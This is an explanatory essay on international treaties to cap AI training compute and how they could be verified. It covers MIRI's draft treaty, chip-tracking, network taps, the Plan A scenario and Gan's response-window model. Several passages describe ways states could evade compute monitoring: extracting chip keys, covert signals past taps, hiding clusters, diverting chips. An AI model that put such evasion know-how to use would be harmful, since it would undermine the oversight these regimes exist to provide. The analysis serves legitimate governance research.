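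A group that stayed under the limit on unmonitored chips could hardly train a banned model, because sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The 758 H100s that a foreign data centre can still rent to Chinese customers without a licence would need 38 days.

The training limit is low by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train its V3 model. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

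A fixed limit would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three years could match one that takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept the monitoring. It also doubts that the restrictions can last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If they can't last, a state that permanently gave up its chips would be protected only for a time.

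The plan is a form of matching restraint because its limits would also bind Washington and Beijing, whereas no nuclear-weapon state offered to disarm in exchange for a regional zone. Scher and colleagues think both countries have to take part because, if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. That estimate also suggests that three years of export controls had gained the United States little time.

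Even so, equal limits on training would leave states in very unequal positions. If a great power kept 100,000 H100-equivalents in monitored data centres to run existing models and then expelled the inspectors, it could pass the banned threshold in about seven hours and reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a month. A small state with no large cluster could not do the same. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they chose to keep existing chips so that people could still benefit from safe AI. Destroying those chips and dismantling the factories that make them could lengthen such a breakout to a decade or more.

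### Who would decide, and who could be attacked

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other governments could suggest amendments, but the Council could adopt changes without their consent. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a model with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, it would have to show inspectors its code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

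The Council also has to approve every challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Either power could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The Security Council's veto creates the same problem for nuclear assurances. The draft lets the Council add members by agreement. It also lets the two powers use their own intelligence services to check on each other, which would reassure them more than anybody else.

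States outside the agreement would be denied AI chips and the machines for making them. In a later post on countries that refuse to join, MIRI adds bans on importing their AI services, limits on raw materials and sabotage of prohibited projects. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and help paying for monitoring. These rewards are much less definite than the penalties. None of the fifteen articles, as described in MIRI's *Summary*, obliges anyone to supply a stated amount of computing. Non-nuclear states found the same weakness in Article IV of the NPT.

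The draft's nearest equivalent to a security guarantee is Article XII, on "protective actions". If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, any member may respond, as a last resort, with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. The attacker must explain its purpose publicly, keep the action proportionate and stop once the threat is gone. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members agree not to retaliate or treat such an attack as aggression.

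A complying state would gain some protection from rivals that broke the rules, but only if a stronger member chose to act. No one promises to defend it from an ordinary invasion, or from a cyberattack that uses a permitted model. It would also accept in advance that others may bomb its data centres if they find the evidence convincing. The Council reviews such attacks afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed that a powerful government can be wrong about another state's weapons.

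Leaving the agreement would be harder than leaving a nuclear-weapon-free zone. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. Afterwards it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms give other states more time to respond, but a member that felt cheated could not take back its chips when it left.

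Taiwan would have the most to fear from these terms. It makes most of the world's AI chips, China claims it, and no treaty obliges the United States to defend it. Scher and colleagues suggest it accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does with the IAEA. China would help govern the regime and receive all the information the regime's technical body collected, while Taiwan would have no seat. Inspections could therefore expose Taiwan's most valuable factories to China, the government most likely to attack them. Many people also believe the world's dependence on those factories helps deter an attack, and limits on AI chips would reduce that dependence. The draft offers Taiwan nothing specific in return for accepting either risk.

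### Starting without the great powers

Another proposal would begin with middle powers, states that have some economic weight but no realistic chance of winning a race to superintelligence. Otherwise, they could only ally with a leading power and hope it respected their independence after winning. Under the proposal, they would form a coalition that takes effect once its members account for at least a fifth of the world's economy and a fifth of its population. The coalition would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing their AI services. Its members would jointly punish dangerous research with penalties that rise from sanctions to complete economic isolation.

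Such a coalition could have real influence if the right countries joined. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, and MIRI points out that two South Korean companies and one American one dominate the supply of a crucial kind of memory. But South Korea and the Netherlands both rely on the United States for their defence. Washington could press members one at a time by imposing tariffs or casting doubt on its protection, and the first to leave would escape the retaliation. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would also discourage governments from joining.

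The coalition also claims a right of self-defence against extremely dangerous AI research, arguing that such research amounts to an imminent armed attack. Many governments would dispute that reading of the UN Charter. Few middle powers could destroy a defended data centre in the United States or China, so their main means of pressure would be trade.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that accept safeguards from a new International AI Agency. Most computing would remain free of controls, since the agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips in use or production. The agency would also promote research and share benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy.

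A state that joins this scheme keeps its compute and can buy more, but gives up the right to use it without oversight. Belfield expects suppliers to insist on oversight because they would not want to equip a "compute haven", a country whose loose rules attract AI companies. Chip suppliers would keep their influence longer than reactor suppliers, because chips become outdated within a few years and buyers have to return for new ones.

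Belfield acknowledges several objections. The agreement would divide the world into states allowed to have a dangerous capability and states forbidden it, a complaint many governments also make about the NPT. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent the conditions. China might see the agreement as another attempt to contain it, though Belfield argues that it would at least gain access to chips that current controls deny it. Excluded states would also have more reason to smuggle chips or make their own. Belfield judged in 2024 that there was little smuggling, but the growth of renting computing power in Southeast Asia shows that a state can get around such a regime without smuggling chips.

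### What would make up for the loss?

| Benefit to a state that accepts limits | Scher and colleagues' draft | Middle-power coalition | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to compute | Monitored data centres, and perhaps shared clusters | Trade with other members | Imports of advanced chips |
| Other shared benefits | Technical help and cost-sharing, with no fixed amounts | Joint absorption of retaliation | Research and benefit-sharing through an agency |
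| Protection from attack | Possible action against projects to build superintelligence | Joint penalties against such projects | None |
| Influence over decisions | Advice only, unless the Council admits new members | A coalition that can begin without a superpower | Safeguards shaped by the agency, with supply in exporters' hands |

States could measure access to foreign compute more easily than any other benefit, but a supplier can withdraw it very quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's data centres are worth 5 a year to it. If it closes them and rents abroad, it gets 4, because foreign services are slower or less suited to its needs. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the supplier cuts it off and it gets nothing, the expected value falls to 3.6. Leaving security aside, the country would want at least 1.4 a year in other benefits. If being cut off would also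 shut down its hospitals and power grid, it would want much more.

Keeping some chips at home under supervision would reduce this risk. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay where they are and remain privately owned, as long as inspectors could monitor them. Their owners could keep running existing models during a dispute. A region that banned large clusters altogether would lose this protection, so it would need firmer promises of access than members of any of these schemes would.

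Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has considered whether middle powers could also ask the United States to put some of its data centres where other states could easily attack them. A supplier that broke its promise would then put its own equipment at risk. This is a crude form of matching restraint, and it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to it. Forethought also suggests that middle powers build factories, robots and power plants that advanced AI would need, so that they have something to withhold. It advises those with nuclear weapons to keep the ability to retaliate after an attack. An AI ban could therefore make nuclear disarmament harder, because governments that gave up AI as a deterrent would want nuclear weapons to replace it.

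The same source makes the more unusual proposal that middle powers could insist that any superintelligence refuse orders to crush them. If developers could build in this refusal reliably, it would be harder to undo than a promise, since a later government could not reverse it just by announcing a new policy. But outsiders would need to check how the model had been trained and whether a secret version existed without the restriction. No government has allowed that kind of access to its most sensitive AI systems, and a state without its own expertise would struggle to interpret what it found.

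None of the three schemes in the table requires anyone to help a member defend itself against AI-enabled attack. Such help would be easier to provide than a nuclear umbrella. A great power could use its best models to find weaknesses in a member's hospitals, banks and power grid, and help repair them before anyone exploited them. The member would see the help in peacetime and keep the repairs even if relations worsened. But it would have to reveal its defences to the helper, which could attack through the same weaknesses. A state that feared the United States would be unlikely to accept American help, just as India saw little value in a nuclear promise from China.

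### Relying on threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of restraint that depends less on promises. They argue that a state close to building a dominant AI would frighten its rivals enough to make them sabotage the project. Rivals could bribe insiders, attack the data centre's software, cut its power supply or, if these failed, bomb it. Each government would expect this and hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. To make it more stable, they recommend that states explain which projects would provoke a response, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

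A state that can threaten to damage a rival's data centres does not have to trust a guarantor. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, and the states most worried about a rival already have the means to damage them. But a region without compute would be poorly equipped for cyberattacks against a country with plenty of it, and most of its members have no missiles that could reach an American or Chinese data centre. They would depend on one great power to restrain the other, with no commitment from either.

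Sabotage is also difficult to time. It has to begin before the dangerous model is finished, because once it is finished its owners can copy the file and move it elsewhere. Outsiders can't reliably tell how close a project is to completion, so a government may act too late, or act too early and start a war by attacking an ordinary data centre.

Iran's experience suggests that sabotage can delay a programme without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran rebuilt its programme. Since the air strikes of 2025, inspectors have been unable to check its stockpile. Scher and colleagues would rely first on agreed limits and use sabotage only as a last resort, which at least gives a threatened state a way to show that it is complying.

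### What the United States and China have agreed

Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington in late September 2026. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel to communicate about incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

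Trump and Xi did not agree to limit either country's AI. Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", while Xi called for keeping AI under human control (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Afterward, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and saw no reason to share technology with a country that was behind (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This is Fearon's commitment problem from the stronger side, since a government that expects to stay ahead sees little to gain from a limit.

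The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had restricted China's access to rented chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without one. China's Xinhua news agency quoted Xi more broadly as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts. China's official summary also promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and the dispute over chips continued.

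A rule that a person must approve an attack does not limit the attack itself, so a commander could still order an AI system to disable another country's power grid. The published accounts of the two summits also do not mention a cap on training, an inventory of chips, inspections, or any promise to third countries.

MIRI's proposed path to a treaty begins with smaller steps. In the first stage, the United States and China would jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking the chips on their own territory. They would wait until the second stage to open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs. The incident channel agreed in September belongs to the second stage. The two governments have not made the joint promise from the first stage, although of these steps it would do the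 most for a country with no chips of its own.

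## How could limits on AI compute be verified?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents, but neither has offered to let the other check its data centres. If they ever agreed to limit AI training, inspectors would have to confirm that the data centres each government declared were doing only what it said, and look for any it had left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem this way. Iraq's secret nuclear work showed that inspectors need to do both.

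Inspectors in a region that banned large data centres altogether would only need to search for them. Any large cluster there would itself be a breach, so inspectors could skip the harder task of determining what it was computing. But companies in the region could still rent computing time abroad, so somebody would have to check the foreign data centres that supplied it.

### Six layers of verification

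Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts and describe six largely independent ways to detect a violation. They consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months.

| Layer | How it would work | What exists now | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | Some AI chips can prove which software they have loaded | Extract the chip's secret keys, or plant a flaw at the factory |
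| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips | Early pilots | Send data by a route the taps miss |
| Power meters and other sensors | Total activity has to match the declared jobs | Ordinary meters, but no reliable way to interpret them | Exaggerate how much power the declared jobs need |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in secret | Models in financial regulation | Use a small, loyal team |
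| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Precedent in chemical weapons inspections | Choose and coach the witnesses |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and satellites | In use for decades | Keep the project small and scattered |

The methods that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress on many problems.

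Combining the layers helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of six layers has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation within a year (an invented figure). If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or 88 per cent. But a government that could keep inspectors out of a building would defeat the taps, the sensors and the interviews together.

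### Auditing a declared data centre

Most of the recent technical work resembles financial auditing. Suppose an operator declares that a data centre is only answering customers' questions with an existing model. Devices on the cables record all the data that enters or leaves and compute a hash of each piece, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data. The inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the operator has to send a random sample, chosen by the inspectors, to a secure facility that repeats the calculation. If the declared model does not produce the recorded answer, the chips were doing something else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes the recording stage in detail.

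Choosing jobs at random keeps the amount of repeated work small. If one job in a hundred is false, inspectors who check 300 jobs have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false job. They also don't need to see the company's model or its customers' messages, as long as the secure facility reveals only whether the answers match. Coe and Vaynman found that a deal is always possible when inspectors learn only whether a state is complying, and this method would bring AI inspections close to that case.

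Neither government is likely to trust checking equipment the other built. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design published by MIRI, therefore separates the fast computers that repeat the work from the simple devices that compute fingerprints and control what leaves the facility. Engineers from both countries could examine these simple devices much more thoroughly than a modern AI chip. The facility would have no connection to outside networks.

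An operator could still try to smuggle information past the taps by hiding it in the exact timing of messages or in parts of them that nobody normally reads. The fingerprinting proposal includes a gateway that would strip out such signals. Somebody could also carry a storage drive out of the building, so guarding the cables would not be enough.

The equipment is at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A large data centre has thousands of racks. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists basic questions that engineers have yet to answer, including whether the light in an optical cable stays strong enough after a tap diverts part of it, and whether factories could make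 enough taps in time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates, more optimistically, that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It sees much poorer prospects for verifying AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where inspections would meet severe political resistance.

Honest operators will also fail some checks, because chips and software have faults. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a deliberate violation, and cites governments' overconfidence about Iraq's weapons. It recommends testing the system for typical false alarms beforehand, and agreeing on how to investigate failed checks until either a fault or bad faith is established.

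Power meters would provide a separate check on total computing, but as with accounting at a large nuclear plant, a small percentage error could hide a large amount. If inspectors can estimate the computing done by 100,000 chips to within 5 per cent, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. At the speeds used below, those 5,000 chips could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, in less than five days. An operator could hide even more computing by running the declared jobs inefficiently and attributing the extra power use to them.

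### Chips that check themselves

Some processors already offer "confidential computing", which encrypts their work and lets them send a signed statement of which software they have loaded. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an overview of verification research from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, this can prove that the expected model is running and that nobody has tampered with the code. But the proof is only as trustworthy as the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, and current versions offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. A government keeps its own chips for years, which gives it plenty of time to open some of them.

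Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which Baker and colleagues group with network taps, would give more protection. Their designers want to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small security processor, which would monitor the data going in and out and could block jobs that broke the agreed rules. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chip. Suitable enclosures still have to be designed and manufactured. A state could defeat the system by opening an enclosure without triggering its alarm, by finding a flaw in the security processor, or by using chips without one.

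The same hardware could also enforce an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which each member would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could withhold it to stop them from developing AI. A threatened state would then have a guarantee it could use by itself, without persuading an ally to go to war. But it would have to give its rivals the same power over its own data centres, including any that its hospitals and banks relied on. Baker and colleagues propose reducing this danger by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

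### Following chips from factory to site

These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, therefore considers controls on the movement of chips as well as changes to their design. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors stationed at them could register nearly every new chip. They could then track each chip to its buyer and data centre, and later to its resale or destruction.

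Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, estimates who owns Nvidia's chips by combining company disclosures, analysts' figures and capital spending. It assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, because it has seen no sign of significant sales abroad. These estimates show roughly how much computing power the biggest companies own, but inspectors would need an address for each chip. If 1 per cent of ten million recorded chips were missing, 100,000 would be unaccounted for.

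Inspection is the simplest way to close the gap. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and compare their serial numbers with the factory's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, points out that inspections could start immediately if governments granted access. A state could try to pass off counterfeit chips as real ones. It could also move chips between buildings ahead of the inspectors, much as it might borrow nuclear material for the day of an inspection. Surprise visits to several sites on the same day would make moving chips harder.

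**Location checks** would need fewer visits. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip has not moved from Ireland to China, but not which building it is in. Scher and Thiergart warn that somebody who extracted the key could reply from the approved site while the chip was used elsewhere. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, members of both houses of the US Congress introduced bills in May 2025, each titled the Chip Security Act, to require such checks on export-controlled chips.

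A state planning to cheat would probably divert chips before the agreement began, while nobody was counting them. Smugglers and shell companies have already moved chips past American export controls. China could also hold back some of the chips it makes itself, so inspectors would need its factories' past production records as well as access to new output.

### How small could a hidden site be?

The time that a hidden cluster needs to reach a training limit is

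time = limit ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

Sixteen H100s, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and running at 50 per cent utilisation, perform 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. They would take 125 million seconds, or about four years, to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (about five years at the 40 per cent utilisation used earlier). At 50 per cent, a thousand H100s would take two million seconds, or about 23 days.

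Better training methods shorten these times. The table uses an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to match that result after one year of progress | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 16 months | 54 days |
| 100 | 33 weeks | 11 weeks | 9 days |
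| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 days | 21 hours |
| 10,000 | 56 hours | 19 hours | 2 hours |

A thousand H100s fit into about thirty racks in one large room. They draw a little over a megawatt, about as much as a small factory, so the site would not stand out in satellite images or electricity bills. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the start instead of searching for hidden buildings. To catch a cluster of this size, a government would have to notice that a thousand chips were missing out of millions.

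A project willing to train for a year needs even fewer chips and could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with 63 H100s today. After a year of progress in training methods at the assumed rate, it could match that result with 21, and after three years with three. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. After about fifteen months of progress, one of those clusters could match today's banned run in a year of training. An agreement would therefore have to lower its limits repeatedly or slow the progress. The assumed rate comes from a period when thousands of people were openly working on better methods, so banning that work should slow progress, though nobody can say by how much.

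A small site can break a low limit much more easily than a high one. The same thousand chips would need more than six years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with today's methods, and sixteen chips would need almost 400 years. So a state could technically violate the MIRI draft from a rented warehouse and still be far from building the strongest AI. How much a rival should worry depends on what a model just above the limit can do.

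### Checking what researchers do

Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on training because developing new ideas often takes very little computing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in total. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in about three days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

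Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project eventually has to test its methods on more chips, which makes it easier to detect. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance frontier AI research. Scher informally guesses that if governments made this research a crime, the effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, as investors and most law-abiding researchers left.

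Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, five of which would discourage violations more than they would verify anything. Many have precedents in other fields:

- The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families.
- American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies in the same way.
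- The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in any member state, with no right of refusal. No member has ever requested one.

A company could also run an AI system that reads its researchers' code and flags banned methods without showing the code to outsiders. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system received all the code and that nobody could trick it.

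These methods should work best on companies that want to stay within the law. A secret state project could recruit loyal staff and guard them closely. Scher also suggests lie detectors, despite the weak evidence for them, and sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters for illegal projects. Some governments would find these measures too intrusive, and Scher accepts that a few may prove undesirable.

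AI systems will probably do more and more of the research. A project could copy them freely, so it would need fewer people who might reveal it. But inspectors could record everything these systems did in a declared data centre without the objections that recording human researchers would raise.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published the most detailed scenario for a verified agreement in July 2026. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when that benefits them. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two powers reach a deal around 2029, hold AI at about the level of the best human experts from 2035, and wait until around 2040 to build superintelligence.

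*Introducing Plan A*, a post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, summarises how the deal would work. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, with inspectors at the factories. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to "whitesites", licensed data centres that each country's auditors could inspect and monitor. The post estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Other countries would follow the rules as observers with little real voting power. In return, they would get some data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems produced.

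The planners think the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In a comment on the project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a reader quotes a more detailed estimate from one of the plan's supplements that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The same reader puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the project replied that this figure does not allow for detection.

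That many chips could pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 22 minutes, so this level of tracking would be useless for enforcing the MIRI draft's limit. The AI Futures Project accepts the gap because it asks how long a hidden project would need to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. Its best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would go through this six times more slowly, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If each tenfold cut slowed progress by the same factor, a hidden project with a hundredth of a leading company's compute would take about 36 years to make the progress the company would make in one. The likely range gives 12 to 64 years. The planners' own estimate is more than a decade, but it depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which nobody has measured well.

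The cost of the equipment looks manageable. In a summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of building a new one.

Critics have focused on the politics. The planners call the deal "trustless" because each side should be safe even if the other tries its hardest to cheat. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that the project's own assessment lists core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring,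 as not started or not on track. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan would make computing visible without settling how the two governments would make decisions together.

Other readers feared a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that inspectors could leave ordinary devices alone, because a cheater would need 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. This is reassuring as long as training takes that much computing power. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that no such deal would be possible once academic hardware could train a dangerous model, so it proposes finishing the work within a few decades. It sets a shorter deadline of a decade or two because the agreement itself might collapse.

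The planners estimate that a covert Chinese project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of success, and conclude that China would not find it worth trying. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that China might still benefit from signing an agreement and cheating, even if its hidden project never caught up, because the agreement would slow the United States.

The most serious criticism of Plan A is that its collapse could start a much faster race than the one it had prevented. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the plan would hold back software from about 2030 while total compute grew a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The extra chips could help with safety research, but if the agreement collapsed, governments could turn them all to building stronger AI. The AI Futures Project takes the point seriously, and its follow-up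 post suggests working out a version that limits compute instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce.

### How a pause shortens the response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause can last as compute grows. Like nuclear safeguards, the model compares the time a cheater needs with the time available to respond, and it adds the cost of monitoring.

Two countries have stopped improving their AI. The follower is six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, twice its original lag. In Gan's model, these two figures imply that about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the catch-up time is

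T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap in ability, δ is the share of that gap that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research.

Both countries keep building data centres during the pause. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months and research capacity every twelve, so a breakout that starts later goes faster. A leader that watched only the other country's published models would see no change in the gap, even though it had less and less time to respond. If the follower cheats in month 12, it catches up after 8.61 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow by month 12.

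Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. The example gives each country 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average, it catches a cheat within a window of w months with probability 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. A country that gets caught ends up in the race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when

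m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m in the same units. A country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept monitoring only if m is at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Cooperation requires both conditions to hold, which they can only do if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Can the agreement hold? |
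|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never sign. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the agreement ends at month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

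Gan describes the results as conditional boundaries, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Small changes in the assumptions can shift the dates substantially. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive in itself. If reaching the final stage first mattered instead, the follower's breakout would fail in the main example, because the leader would restart on schedule and still win.

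Even where Gan's agreement holds, it offers limited safety. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors catch cheating in time in only 32 per cent of cases. A government with these payoffs would still expect to lose by cheating, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A state that feared for its survival would want far more certainty, and the monitoring needed to provide it would cost more than either country in the example would pay.

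The response window shrinks as long as compute keeps growing and the pause keeps everything else fixed, and this result is more robust than the dates. Plan A's main pause would last five years. Under the plan, compute would double only about every thirteen months between 2033 and 2040, roughly half as fast as Gan assumes, so the window would shrink more slowly. A cap on new data centres would help more directly. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the military secrets that inspections might expose, which could matter more if Rodriguez and Cox's figures are right.

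### How much notice should a state give before leaving?

A state can also leave an agreement openly. Finke bases the notice period on the case in which a member would most want to leave, when a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. If that country has just bought enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them, the members need to be free to act before it finishes. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is around four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. About 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required longer notice.

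Finke assumes that members cannot reliably detect or prevent a build-up outside the agreement. If they could track chips worldwide, they would know about the purchase in advance and could accept a longer period. If construction were faster, the period would need to be shorter. Finke also assumes that the United States and China both belong, and that members have no technical means to stop one another's AI development, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement is a loss of reputation.

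The twelve-month withdrawal period in Scher and colleagues' draft would protect the remaining members better. Finke's shorter period would make it easier for a cautious government to join, because it could leave sooner if its view of the risks changed. Finke would combine the exit clause with a fixed initial term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming AI development.

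Four months would suit a great power with monitored data centres better than a small state that had closed its clusters. The small state would first have to build a new cluster, and do it as fast as the fastest construction on record.
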